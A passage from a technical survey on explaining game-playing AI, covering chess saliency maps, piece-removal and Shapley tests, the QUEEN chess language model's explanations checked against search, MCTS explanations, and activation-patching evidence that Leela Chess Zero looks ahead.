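| Without the knight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Without the queen | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
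| Without the pawn | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

In the original position, A's share is e² / (e² + e + e), or 0.576. Without the knight it is 1 / (1 + e + e), or 0.155, so Δ*p* is 0.42. Moves B and C are still equally good, so *D* is 0 and *K* is 1. The knight's score is therefore 2 × 0.42 / 1.42, or 0.59. The queen's score is zero, as intended.

The formula scores the pawn too high. Removing the pawn leaves A's value unchanged and only makes B better, so its score should be low. But the formula gives it 0.46, compared with 0.50 if *K* had been 1. If B's value had risen to 5 instead of 3, the pawn's score would be 0.57, almost as high as the knight's. Improving B reduces A's share, which raises Δ*p*, and *K* can't fall far enough to compensate. When the *n* other moves start out equally good, *K* never drops below 1 / (1 + ln *n*), which is 0.59 for two moves and 0.23 for thirty. It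 can fall further if the move that improves started out bad.

The scores also depend on the units. If the values in the table were in centipawns (200, 100 and 100), the knight's score would be almost 1 and the pawn's about 0.74. A map therefore reflects choices in the formula as well as the program's response.

### Marks from experts and help for players

Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three experts with ratings above 2200 to mark the pieces that were important for playing it. They counted a piece as important if at least two experts marked it. SARFA identified these pieces better than the two earlier methods. The area under its ROC curve was 0.92, which means a randomly chosen important piece had a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. The area was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random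 piece that the experts had left unmarked.

The researchers also gave fifteen puzzles to forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, some with a map and some without.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

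SARFA's maps helped players, but the maps from both earlier methods seem to have made them perform worse. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer's maps were marginally better than no map, but their figures contradict this.

Neither study can establish what the engine relied on. The project's web page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes the marks as a record of "what experts actually pay attention to". The experts worked out why a move was good without any information about how Stockfish had found it, so their marks test plausibility. The version in the study, Stockfish 10, used a search that scored positions with hand-written rules rather than a neural network. An expert might mark a bishop because it guards an escape square, while the engine might choose the move because of a different line in its search tree.

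The player study measures usefulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that usefulness does not establish faithfulness. SARFA computes its map from the move the engine chose, which in these puzzles is normally the answer. A player who sees two or three highlighted pieces has fewer moves to consider, whether or not the engine relied on those pieces.

SARFA has some claim to faithfulness because each score comes from intervening on the engine and measuring the change in the move values. Whether the experts agreed with the maps does not affect the strength of that claim.

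### Removing a piece and playing on

Another way to check a map is to remove the piece it ranks highest and see who wins. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) reports such experiments, which he ran with Yngvi Björnsson on the board game Breakthrough. Each player starts with two rows of identical pieces, which move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. The first player to reach the far side wins, and there are no draws.

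Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network by having it play 630,000 games against itself on a five-by-six board. The network estimates who is winning, and the attribution methods had to explain that estimate. The researchers took 10,000 positions from self-play and had the program play each one out, both as it stood and after removing one piece from the player to move. On a scale from −1 to 1, the network's estimate averaged 0.00 for the "even" positions and 0.90 for the "winning" ones. These are the proportions of games won by the player to move.

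| Method choosing the piece | Even, highest removed | Even, lowest removed | Winning, highest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No piece removed | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

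In winning positions, removing the lowest-ranked piece made no difference, whichever method ranked the pieces. In even positions, the gap between the first two columns is more informative than either column alone. With Integrated Gradients, removing the highest-ranked piece lowered the win rate by 0.13, but removing the lowest-ranked one still lowered it by 0.08. LIME and Shapley value sampling, which remove pieces in many combinations, had the largest gaps.

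Occlusion was best at finding the single piece whose removal hurt the player's chances most, but it did poorly when Pálsson and Björnsson removed the lowest-ranked pieces one after another. Following the rankings from LIME and Shapley value sampling preserved the player's chances longest. These two methods also gave high scores to the piece that would reach the far side four moves later (counting both players' moves), while occlusion did worst at this. The bias in the checkmate masks seems to recur here, since each test favors methods that remove pieces the way it does. Occlusion removes one piece at a time, whereas LIME and Shapley value sampling try many combinations.

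Removing the piece that Shapley value sampling ranked lowest raised the win rate in even positions from 0.51 to 0.58. Pálsson suggests that the removal may help a player avoid *zugzwang*, where every available move worsens the player's position. This is possible, but a player with fewer pieces also has fewer harmless moves. In either case, the removal did more than delete an unimportant part of the input.

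The win rate is also an indirect check on the explanation. Suppose the network greatly overvalues a piece that is useless in play. A faithful map of the network's estimate would rank that piece highest, but removing it would cause few extra losses, so the map would score badly. The win rate is therefore a better measure of how much each piece matters to this program's play than of how much it affects the network's estimate.

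### What else changes when a piece disappears

Pálsson argues that removal suits games better than photographs, because a board with a piece missing is usually still a valid position, while a photograph of a cat with its head removed is a damaged picture. This is convincing for Breakthrough, where pieces disappear all the time, but harder to apply to chess. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) rejects such methods for chess because it is not obvious how to alter a position and keep it "close" to the original.

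In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) define a piece's value as the engine's evaluation of the position minus its evaluation without the piece. This method fails when removing the piece makes the position illegal. In one world championship game, a black rook on g6 stands between a white piece on e4 and the black king on h7. If the rook is removed on White's turn, the position is illegal because White could capture the king. The rook's most important function, shielding the king, is therefore what prevents the method from valuing it. Illegal positions and random variation in the engine's output left about 1% of the values in their data missing, and Tang and colleagues did not check whether the missing values biased the rest.

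A chess engine may not flag an illegal position. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave Stockfish a position with a white pawn on the first rank, where no white pawn can stand. Stockfish evaluated the position as a 511-centipawn advantage for White, although it has no true value.

Even when the new position is legal, the size of the change can mislead. Tang and colleagues averaged their results over more than twelve million pieces and found that a rook was worth 3.77 pawns and a queen 5.14. On a standard modern scale, they are worth 5 and 9.75. The researchers suspect the difference arises because Stockfish now ties its evaluation to the chances of winning. A player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose, so losing a queen instead can't lower the chances of winning by three times as much.

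Removing pieces one at a time also misses pieces that can substitute for each other, the problem that Faber and colleagues described for patterns in graphs. In one such position, White has a queen on g7, pawns on f6 and h6, and a king far away, while Black has only a king on g8. This is checkmate, because the queen covers every escape square and the pawns protect it. If either pawn is removed, the other still protects the queen, so the position remains checkmate. Neither pawn is therefore essential under the removal rule, even though the black king could capture the queen if both were removed.

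*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) addresses this with Shapley values, which average a piece's effect over all the combinations of other pieces. This is equivalent to adding the pieces to the board in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. In the position above, if checkmate counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the queen completes the mate in four of the six orders and each pawn in one, so the queen gets 2/3 and each pawn 1/6.

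The two approaches give different numbers for ordinary positions too. In Spinnato's example, two white rooks face a black queen, and the engine rates the position as even. Removing either rook lowers White's chances by about 0.22, and removing the queen raises them by about 0.50. The Shapley values are 0.28 for each rook and −0.56 for the queen, and they sum to zero. Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value is not the effect of removing it from the position on the board.

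Averaging over combinations of pieces also produces many more strange positions. When a position is illegal, Spinnato gives the move to the other player, and if that doesn't help, he scores it as a draw. Both fixes add scores to the average that don't evaluate the intended position. The number of combinations doubles with each added piece, and he puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings. The starting position of a chess game has 30, or more than a billion combinations.

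No version of removal can measure a king's importance, since a chess position without a king has no meaning. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* avoids this by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them. On 102 puzzles, this adaptation of LIME performed about as well as existing methods, and it could also estimate the king's importance. Puri and colleagues point out that removal can't measure the importance of an empty square either, although a move often works because a line is open. They propose measuring it by adding pieces. A new piece on an open file would block the line, but it would also attack and defend other squares, so the program's response would again combine several effects.

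## Chess moves explained in words and checked by search: QUEEN

Removing a piece shows how much a position depends on it. But a player usually justifies a move by describing what comes next, for example that if White takes the pawn, Black takes the knight, and White takes the bishop. A search tree consists of such lines, so it is an obvious reference point for the explanations given by QUEEN, the chess language model built by Bhaskar and colleagues.

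### How search values a move

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described the basic search method. In principle, a computer could work out whether a position is won, drawn or lost by following every line of play to the end of the game. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each player, there are about 10¹²⁰ lines. At one line per microsecond, choosing the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. A practical program has to stop after a few moves and estimate the value of each position it reaches. These positions are called the *leaves* of the search tree. Shannon's example formula counts a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five and a bishop or knight as three, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of legal moves.

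The program then works backwards from the leaves. It assumes that White will choose the move with the highest value and Black the reply with the lowest, so the method is called *minimax*. If *f*(*m*, *r*) is the estimated value for White after move *m* and reply *r*, the position is worth

maxₘ minᵣ *f*(*m*, *r*).

Suppose White has two moves. Move A is a quiet rook move. In Move B, a knight captures a pawn, and Black's bishop can then capture the knight. The values below are in centipawns, and a *ply* is one turn by one player.

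| White's move | Black's reply | Value after two plies | Value after White's best next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quiet rook move | A1: pawn advance | +20 | +30 |
| A: quiet rook move | A2: knight move | +10 | +25 |
| B: knight takes pawn | B1: bishop takes knight | −180 | +120 |
| B: knight takes pawn | B2: bishop retreats | +120 | +130 |

A two-ply search scores A at +10, the lower of +20 and +10, and B at −180. It recommends A, with the principal variation A, A2. A third ply lets White recapture the bishop. The scores are now +25 for A and +120 for B, so the search recommends B. The two-ply search had stopped in the middle of an exchange, when White was a piece down for only one turn. Shannon warned that such evaluations are meaningless and wanted programs to keep searching until the position was quiet. A fourth ply could reverse the recommendation again if Black can capture the piece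 that recaptured.

Programs save time by skipping branches that can't change the result. In the two-ply search, once the program has found that A is worth +10 and that reply B1 reduces B to −180, it can skip B2, because Black already has a reply that makes B worse than A. This is called *alpha-beta pruning*.

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds its tree one position at a time and explores some moves more deeply than others. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes the version in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. The program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. A neural network gives that position a value and each legal move there a probability. The program includes the value in the running average of every move on the path, then starts again from the top of the tree. After a set number of these passes, it plays the move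 it has visited most often.

On the way down, as Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, explain, the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* the probability the network gives it, *N*(*s*, *a*) the number of visits to the move, Σ*N* the number of visits to all the moves in the position, and *C* a factor that controls exploration. If *C* = 1 and there are 100 visits in total, a move with an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.50 and 80 visits scores 0.16. A move with an average value of 0.05, a probability of 0.05 and 20 visits scores 0.07, so the program visits the first move next. A move to which the network gives a low probability may get very few visits, however good it is.

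### How QUEEN learned to write explanations

QUEEN combines a chess network with a language model. The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. This network plays at close to superhuman strength without searching, but outputs only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. The language model, SmolLM3, is small and produces fluent text but has little chess knowledge. Bhaskar and colleagues added 16 blocks to SmolLM3 that let it use the activations of Leela's layers as it generates text.

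They first trained only these blocks and new symbols for squares and pieces, using questions that a program could answer. The questions were about where a piece stood or which pieces would attack a square after up to eight further moves. On new questions, the model was right 99.97% of the time about the placement of pieces and 96.07% of the time about moves and attacks in future positions. The next stage of training used example explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote them for 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. They define a mistake as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%, according to Stockfish.

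The main training loop applies a step of minimax to explanations. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. A program plays each move on the board, and the model explains the three resulting positions, giving each a value from the opponent's point of view. If those values are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns, the first move is best and the original position is worth +2.25. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one explanation of the original position, including why the other two moves are worse. The first model then trains on the merged explanations, so that it learns to write in one pass what previously took several. The loop ran seven times, with at least 150,000 examples in each round.

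Stockfish checks the moves. If all three promising moves are mistakes, the program replaces the worst with Stockfish's choice. If the explanation of a later position recommends a mistake, the loop restarts from that position. The researchers discard a merged explanation if its main line is worse than the original one where the two diverge, and they replace the final evaluation with Stockfish's.

The loop does not supervise the reasons in the same way as the moves. The program chooses the best move by comparing three numbers, then passes it to Qwen, which is instructed to keep that move even if the prose favours another. Qwen is also told not to add chess knowledge or repair the analysis. A false claim that a move creates a fork can therefore pass from one round to the next, as long as the moves around it are sound.

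### Accuracy, substantiation and coherence

Bhaskar and colleagues tested three qualities. To measure *accuracy*, they had QUEEN play 32 games against eight chess engines of different strengths, which gave it a rating on the Lichess website's scale. To measure *substantiation*, they used Stockfish to check QUEEN's predicted lines (principal variations) on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. The percentages below show how often the first move, or the whole line, contained no mistake. C1-4B, an earlier chess language model of similar size, doesn't predict whole lines.

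| Model | Rating | Puzzles, first move | Puzzles, whole line | Ordinary, first move | Ordinary, whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |
| C1-4B | 514 | 43.2% | – | 38.8% | – |

QUEEN's rating was 1782 after the examples from GPT-5.6-Sol, and after each of the next seven rounds it was 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. With evenly matched opponents and no draws, a rating from 32 games has a standard error of about 60 points. The gap to the grandmasters and the dip in the fifth round could therefore both be chance, but the lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is too large to be explained by chance.

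QUEEN leads in substantiation because it finds a sound first move more often. When its first move in a puzzle was sound, the rest of its line was also free of mistakes 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for GPT-5.6-Sol. On ordinary positions, the figures were 69%, 71% and 71%. The comparison is slightly unfair to QUEEN because it found the first move in more puzzles, probably including harder ones. Still, these results are not evidence that QUEEN is better at showing why a good move works. The test also checks only one line per position, but showing that a move is best requires comparing it with the alternatives.

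For *coherence*, GPT-5.6-Sol scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Model | Fluency | Structural | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.99 | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.98 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.96 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| QUEEN | 4.45 | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| C1-4B | 4.94 | 2.48 | 2.16 |

The structural score covers the moves and lines in the text, which the judge graded with Stockfish's three best lines and an automatic check of the explanation's main line. The conceptual score covers ideas such as forks, pins and outposts, for which the judge had to rely largely on its own understanding of chess. The judge's own explanations were among those it graded. GPT-5.6-Sol came first on the conceptual score, and QUEEN beat only C1-4B. On the judge's scale, 3 means an explanation is generally correct but has serious errors about motifs, and 2 means most of its motifs are wrong.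 Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that invented motifs can survive their training loop, and QUEEN did best where a search could correct it during training.

### What a search can refute

One of QUEEN's explanations concerns a middlegame position with White to move. It recommends moving the queen to c2, followed by Bd6, Rad1, Be6, e4, dxe4 and fxe4, and rejects the alternatives e4 and a3. These are some of its claims.

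| Claim | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| The black knight on f8 is still on its starting square | The rules, and they do: a bishop starts on f8 |
| If White plays e4 at once, Black's knight can reach g4 and attack the bishop on f2 | The rules, but the claim is true |
| Qc2 is White's best move | A search that finds a better one |
| Bd6 is Black's most accurate reply | A search that finds a better one |
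| White is ahead by about 0.54 pawns | A search with a clearly different value |
| Playing e4 at once leaves Black ahead by about 0.32 pawns | A search with a clearly different value |
| On c2 the queen is on a useful diagonal | Nothing, until somebody defines "useful" |
| The move a3 does not address the central tension | Nothing, until somebody defines "central tension" |

Whether the claim about the diagonal is true depends on what "useful" means. By QUEEN's own description, White has a bishop on d3, which blocks the queen's path from c2 towards Black's king. The claim looks false if "useful" means that the queen controls open squares, but it is true if it means that the queen supports the bishop. The explanation also correctly credits Black with the bishop pair, but this can mislead, because players regard the pair as an advantage when only one side has it, and White still has both bishops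 too.

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version of QUEEN whose first examples came from templates. A program measured how each move changed features such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety, then put the largest changes into words, so "more scope" for a knight was defined in code. In the same position, this version also recommends Qc2, predicts Bd6 in reply and puts White ahead by 0.5 pawns. One reason it gives is that Qc2 avoids committing a rook to the d-file too early, but in the explanation from QUEEN itself, a rook moves to the d-file on the next move. Stockfish's evaluation of Qc2 does not depend on which reason is given.

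### Where the tree runs out

Whether a search supports or refutes a claim can depend on how deep the search goes. Maharaj and colleagues tested two 2021 engines on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed endgame that White wins by starting with a knight check on f6. At depth 30, reached in 77 seconds, Stockfish 14 put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns, and the winning check was not among its top five moves. At depth 39, reached in 18 minutes, it put White ahead by 3.99 pawns with that same check. An explanation that recommended the check would have failed against the depth-30 search and passed against the depth-39 search. The reported depth is also only nominal, because Stockfish searches unpromising moves less deeply, and a sacrifice like the one this puzzle requires looks unpromising until the line is nearly complete.

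Leela's tree had a different gap. Leela searched 60 million positions on a corrected version of the puzzle, 92.5% of them in lines that begin with a capture on e3 and 7.4% in lines that begin with the winning check. Its network had given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%. Leela never found the forced mate, but after the researchers played the first move, it found the mate in only 5.5 million positions. Newer engines may well solve this puzzle faster, but in any unfinished search, a line may be missing from the tree, or have a poor value after few visits, because the search has not explored it enough.

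Another difficulty is that Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate the leaves since version 12. According to Maharaj and colleagues, its developers trained that network to predict what the older, hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. Unless a line reaches checkmate or a draw, an engine's +0.54 therefore depends on the output of another network that nobody has explained. The tree shows which leaf decided the value, but explaining why that leaf is good for White still requires explaining a neural network's output.

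### Whether the words reflect the choice

QUEEN generates its text word by word from Leela's activations, without building a search tree, although the text reads like the record of a search, with candidate moves, replies and refutations. So a Stockfish tree can show that the line after Qc2 is sound, but not that QUEEN recommended the move because of that line. Testing whether Leela's network itself represents later moves would require experiments on its activations.

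Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN was taking a shortcut by copying Leela's top-ranked move and then adding a justification. They used 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best. QUEEN chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. QUEEN therefore does not always copy Leela, but even when it picks a different move, the reasons it gives may have played no part in its choice.

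In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested how much a model's explanation reveals about the move it chose. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model that plays chess much worse than QUEEN, explained its moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova masked every explicit mention of a move and had language models guess the move from the board and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38% to 40% of its own moves, but Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered less than 10%. The explanations helped these two models mainly by naming the move. On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama found 4.7% of the moves from the board alone, 7.3% with the masked explanation and 68.0% with the unmasked one, while Qwen3 found 0.7%, 2.0% and 73.7%.

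The guessing models were poor judges because they often failed to return a readable move, and a strong player might recover more from the same words. GPT-4.1-mini's better result may not come from the words either, since it might have picked the same move again from the board alone. In a result that is harder to dismiss, Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank all the legal moves with and without an explanation. A brief explanation taken from an unrelated puzzle reduced the share of puzzles with the correct move in the model's top three from 42% to 26%. This suggests that fluent text can change how a model ranks moves even when the text has nothing to do with the position.

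This suggests an experiment on QUEEN, which writes its analysis before it fills in the best-move field. Someone could edit the reasons, leave the rest alone and see whether the move changes. None of the three tests by Bhaskar and colleagues does this.

### Programs that decide by searching

When a program chooses its move by searching, the recorded search tree is part of how it made the decision, so an explanation can be checked directly against it. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, generate explanations by filling in templates from the recorded statistics. In a game of Breakthrough, their program's chosen move had a modest average score of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the search had followed every reply to the end and proved that the move wins in two turns, and the explanation reports this win. In a game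 of Gomoku (five in a row), the chosen move had an estimated win probability of 54.91%, and 95 other moves had higher estimates. The explanation says that the program did not choose by win probability and cites another statistic, which credits a move for good results in simulations where it was played at any later point.

Because templates are rigid, *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer questions about a recorded search tree. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, first identifies the position, action or path the question is about. Hand-written rules then check whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer. If it doesn't, the framework runs more simulations from the relevant point. The language model then writes an answer from the tree's statistics.

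The researchers tried this on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and must avoid holes. On 21 questions, the model identified the position correctly 20 times and the action 15 times. The rules were right every time about whether the tree had enough evidence. The researchers also checked the final answers for key facts, such as the agent's action and the risk, and 15 of the 21 contained all of them.

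Checking only that an explanation mentions the right facts is a weak test, as their sample answer shows. The model was asked why the agent went left. Its answer was that left had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits, and that the agent had rejected moving down because of a high risk of 34.1%. A few lines later, the same answer listed that risk as 78.4% and the risk of moving left as 58.4%. An evaluator can use the recorded tree to check which figure for moving down is right and to test the stated reason for going left. A program that plays its most visited move, as AlphaZero does, hasn't chosen by average value, even if the most visited move usually has the highest average value too. When the framework adds simulations to answer a "what if" question, the new branches show what the planner would have found, but they can't have influenced a decision it had already made.

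Knowing exactly how a program reached its decision also lets people find where it went wrong. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft 2. The agent looks two decisions ahead, which covers one minute of play. It considers 20 of its own actions against 10 of its opponent's for the first decision, and 5 against 3 for the second, giving up to 3,000 leaves in the search tree. Learned networks predict each new state, select which actions to consider and estimate the chance of winning.

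Five people who had built the software or designed the agent spent about four hours examining trees from games it had lost, concentrating on points just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. They checked the trees against the rules of the game. In one predicted state, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the opponent had units it had no building to produce. In a third, the agent predicted that its own base would be destroyed, which ends the game, but then continued the line and still estimated some chance of winning. In four of six lost games, a script found predictions just before the end that health would rise, sometimes by more than 10%.

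Lam and colleagues didn't run the script on games the agent had won, so it is unclear whether this error helped cause the losses. The people looking for flaws knew the system unusually well, and they could recognise an impossible prediction because the agent's states listed things like base health and numbers of units. Lam and colleagues expect such predictions to be harder to recognise in agents that search over learned internal states, where the entries in the tree may not correspond to anything a person can name.

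## Whether a chess network looks ahead: Leela Chess Zero

A program that searches can record the lines it considered, but Leela's policy network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers and leaves no such record. If the network sacrifices a knight and Stockfish shows that the sacrifice works because of a rook check on the next turn, the network may have represented that check, or it may only have learned that knight sacrifices near the enemy king tend to succeed.

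Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for later moves inside the network. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that they would ideally have found a clear search tree but settled for a broader definition of look-ahead. Under that definition, the network looks ahead if it represents specific moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move.

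### Puzzles with one known line

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the *follow-up*, White's second move in the line.

They chose puzzles using a much weaker network, which has 390,000 weights to Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the weaker network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, because such a move might be easy to guess. Leela had to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%. The opponent's reply had to be obvious, meaning the weaker network gave it at least 50%, so that there was only one follow-up to look for.

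About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Many of them involve sacrifices. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually to capture the piece there.

### Activation patching

Leela is a *transformer*, a network that keeps a separate list of numbers, called an activation, for each part of its input. Leela's input is divided into the 64 squares of the board, so every layer has one activation for g6 and another for h4. The final score of a move depends only on the last layer's activations for the squares where the move starts and lands.

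*Activation patching* replaces one of these activations with the corresponding one from a slightly different position. Jenner and colleagues made this second position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the change only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weaker network rated that move almost as highly as before. A pawn that simply attacks g6 would usually fail this test, because the weaker network would respond to it too. They then used the passing change that altered the weaker network's output least.

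The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the original position through Leela and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Run the altered position and save all its activations.
3. Run the original position again, but replace the activation of one square at one layer, such as h4 at layer 10, with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new probability of the correct move.

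The researchers repeated this for every square and layer. They measured the damage as the fall in the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move.

In the early layers, the altered square necessarily mattered most, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the target square of the first move mattered most because of how the network computes its scores. More surprisingly, the square where the follow-up would land had a large effect in the middle layers. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. Among the 61 remaining squares, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

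The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move any worse.

### How the follow-up reaches the first move

If information about the follow-up is stored at h4, it has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. Transformers pass information between squares through *attention heads*. For each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers.

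When the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest effect. This head often moves information from the follow-up move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting the one attention weight that links those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, though most puzzles did not show it. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

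Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. When the follow-up was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing information out of the move's target square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook move, but the block was meant to hide the move's consequences. In puzzles whose line continued beyond the follow-up, blocking the matching heads reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, had little effect.

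They also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up would land. If *h*(*y*) is the activation of square *y*, and *t* is the target square of the first move, the probe gives each square the score

(*U* *h*(*y*)) · (*V* *h*(*t*)),

plus a constant, and picks the square with the highest score. *U* and *V* are tables of numbers learned from 70% of the puzzles. On the other 30%, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so it was not working out the answer from the board by itself.

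A probe can find information that the network never uses, so this result alone would not establish look-ahead. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed performance, but so did unrelated changes. The evidence that Leela uses the follow-up comes from the patching and the attention heads.

### What the known line can settle

The principal variation, a truth about the task, gives the researchers a reason to examine h4 but doesn't show whether the network uses it. Patching measures an effect on the network, but a researcher who didn't know the line would have no particular reason to connect h4's importance with a rook move on the next turn. The argument for look-ahead needs both, as well as some interpretation, because h4 could matter for another reason. Jenner acknowledged to Filan that this is hard to rule out.

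The result applies to difficult tactical puzzles that Leela solves. Some of these puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. Where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the effects were weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues did not study quiet positions, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also did not test whether it compares several lines, as a search does.

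One critic argued that Leela may have learned multi-move patterns instead of an algorithm. For example, it may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4. Patching h4 would disrupt either one, so it is hard to tell from the experiments above which one Leela learned. The difference should appear in unusual positions, where an algorithm would still work but a pattern learned from ordinary games might not.

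The critic therefore tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. It chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It did better on long mates than on short ones, whereas people who calculate do better on short ones. In the mates it solved, its estimated chance of winning stayed around 40% regardless of the mate's length, though a player who had calculated the mate would be nearly certain of winning.

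This is evidence against the idea that calculation explains most of Leela's strength, but it is less relevant to the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied. The composed problems are so hard that the network may have found many of the first moves by luck, and Jenner and colleagues had used the weaker network to screen out lucky guesses. The critic also accepted that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would fit the results.

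### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh plies, the solver's third and fourth moves. Patching the target square of the fifth ply affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves. Its accuracy for the seventh ply was low, but still higher than that of a probe on a random network.

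Cruz sorted the puzzles by which of the three moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the follow-up lands on a different square. In a "123" puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 was most important in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. The mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found therefore applies more narrowly than their averages suggest, because their filtered set consisted largely of the kind of puzzle in which it is strongest.

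Within that kind, though, the mechanism seems fairly general. L12H12 responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred at the start of the line, two plies later or four plies later. This is some evidence that the network has not memorised a separate rule for each position, but a general rule about arrangements of squares is still a sort of pattern. Cruz says the experiments cannot determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

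Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network processes both follow-ups, but not necessarily that it compares them. Move probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one of the two top moves will raise the other's.

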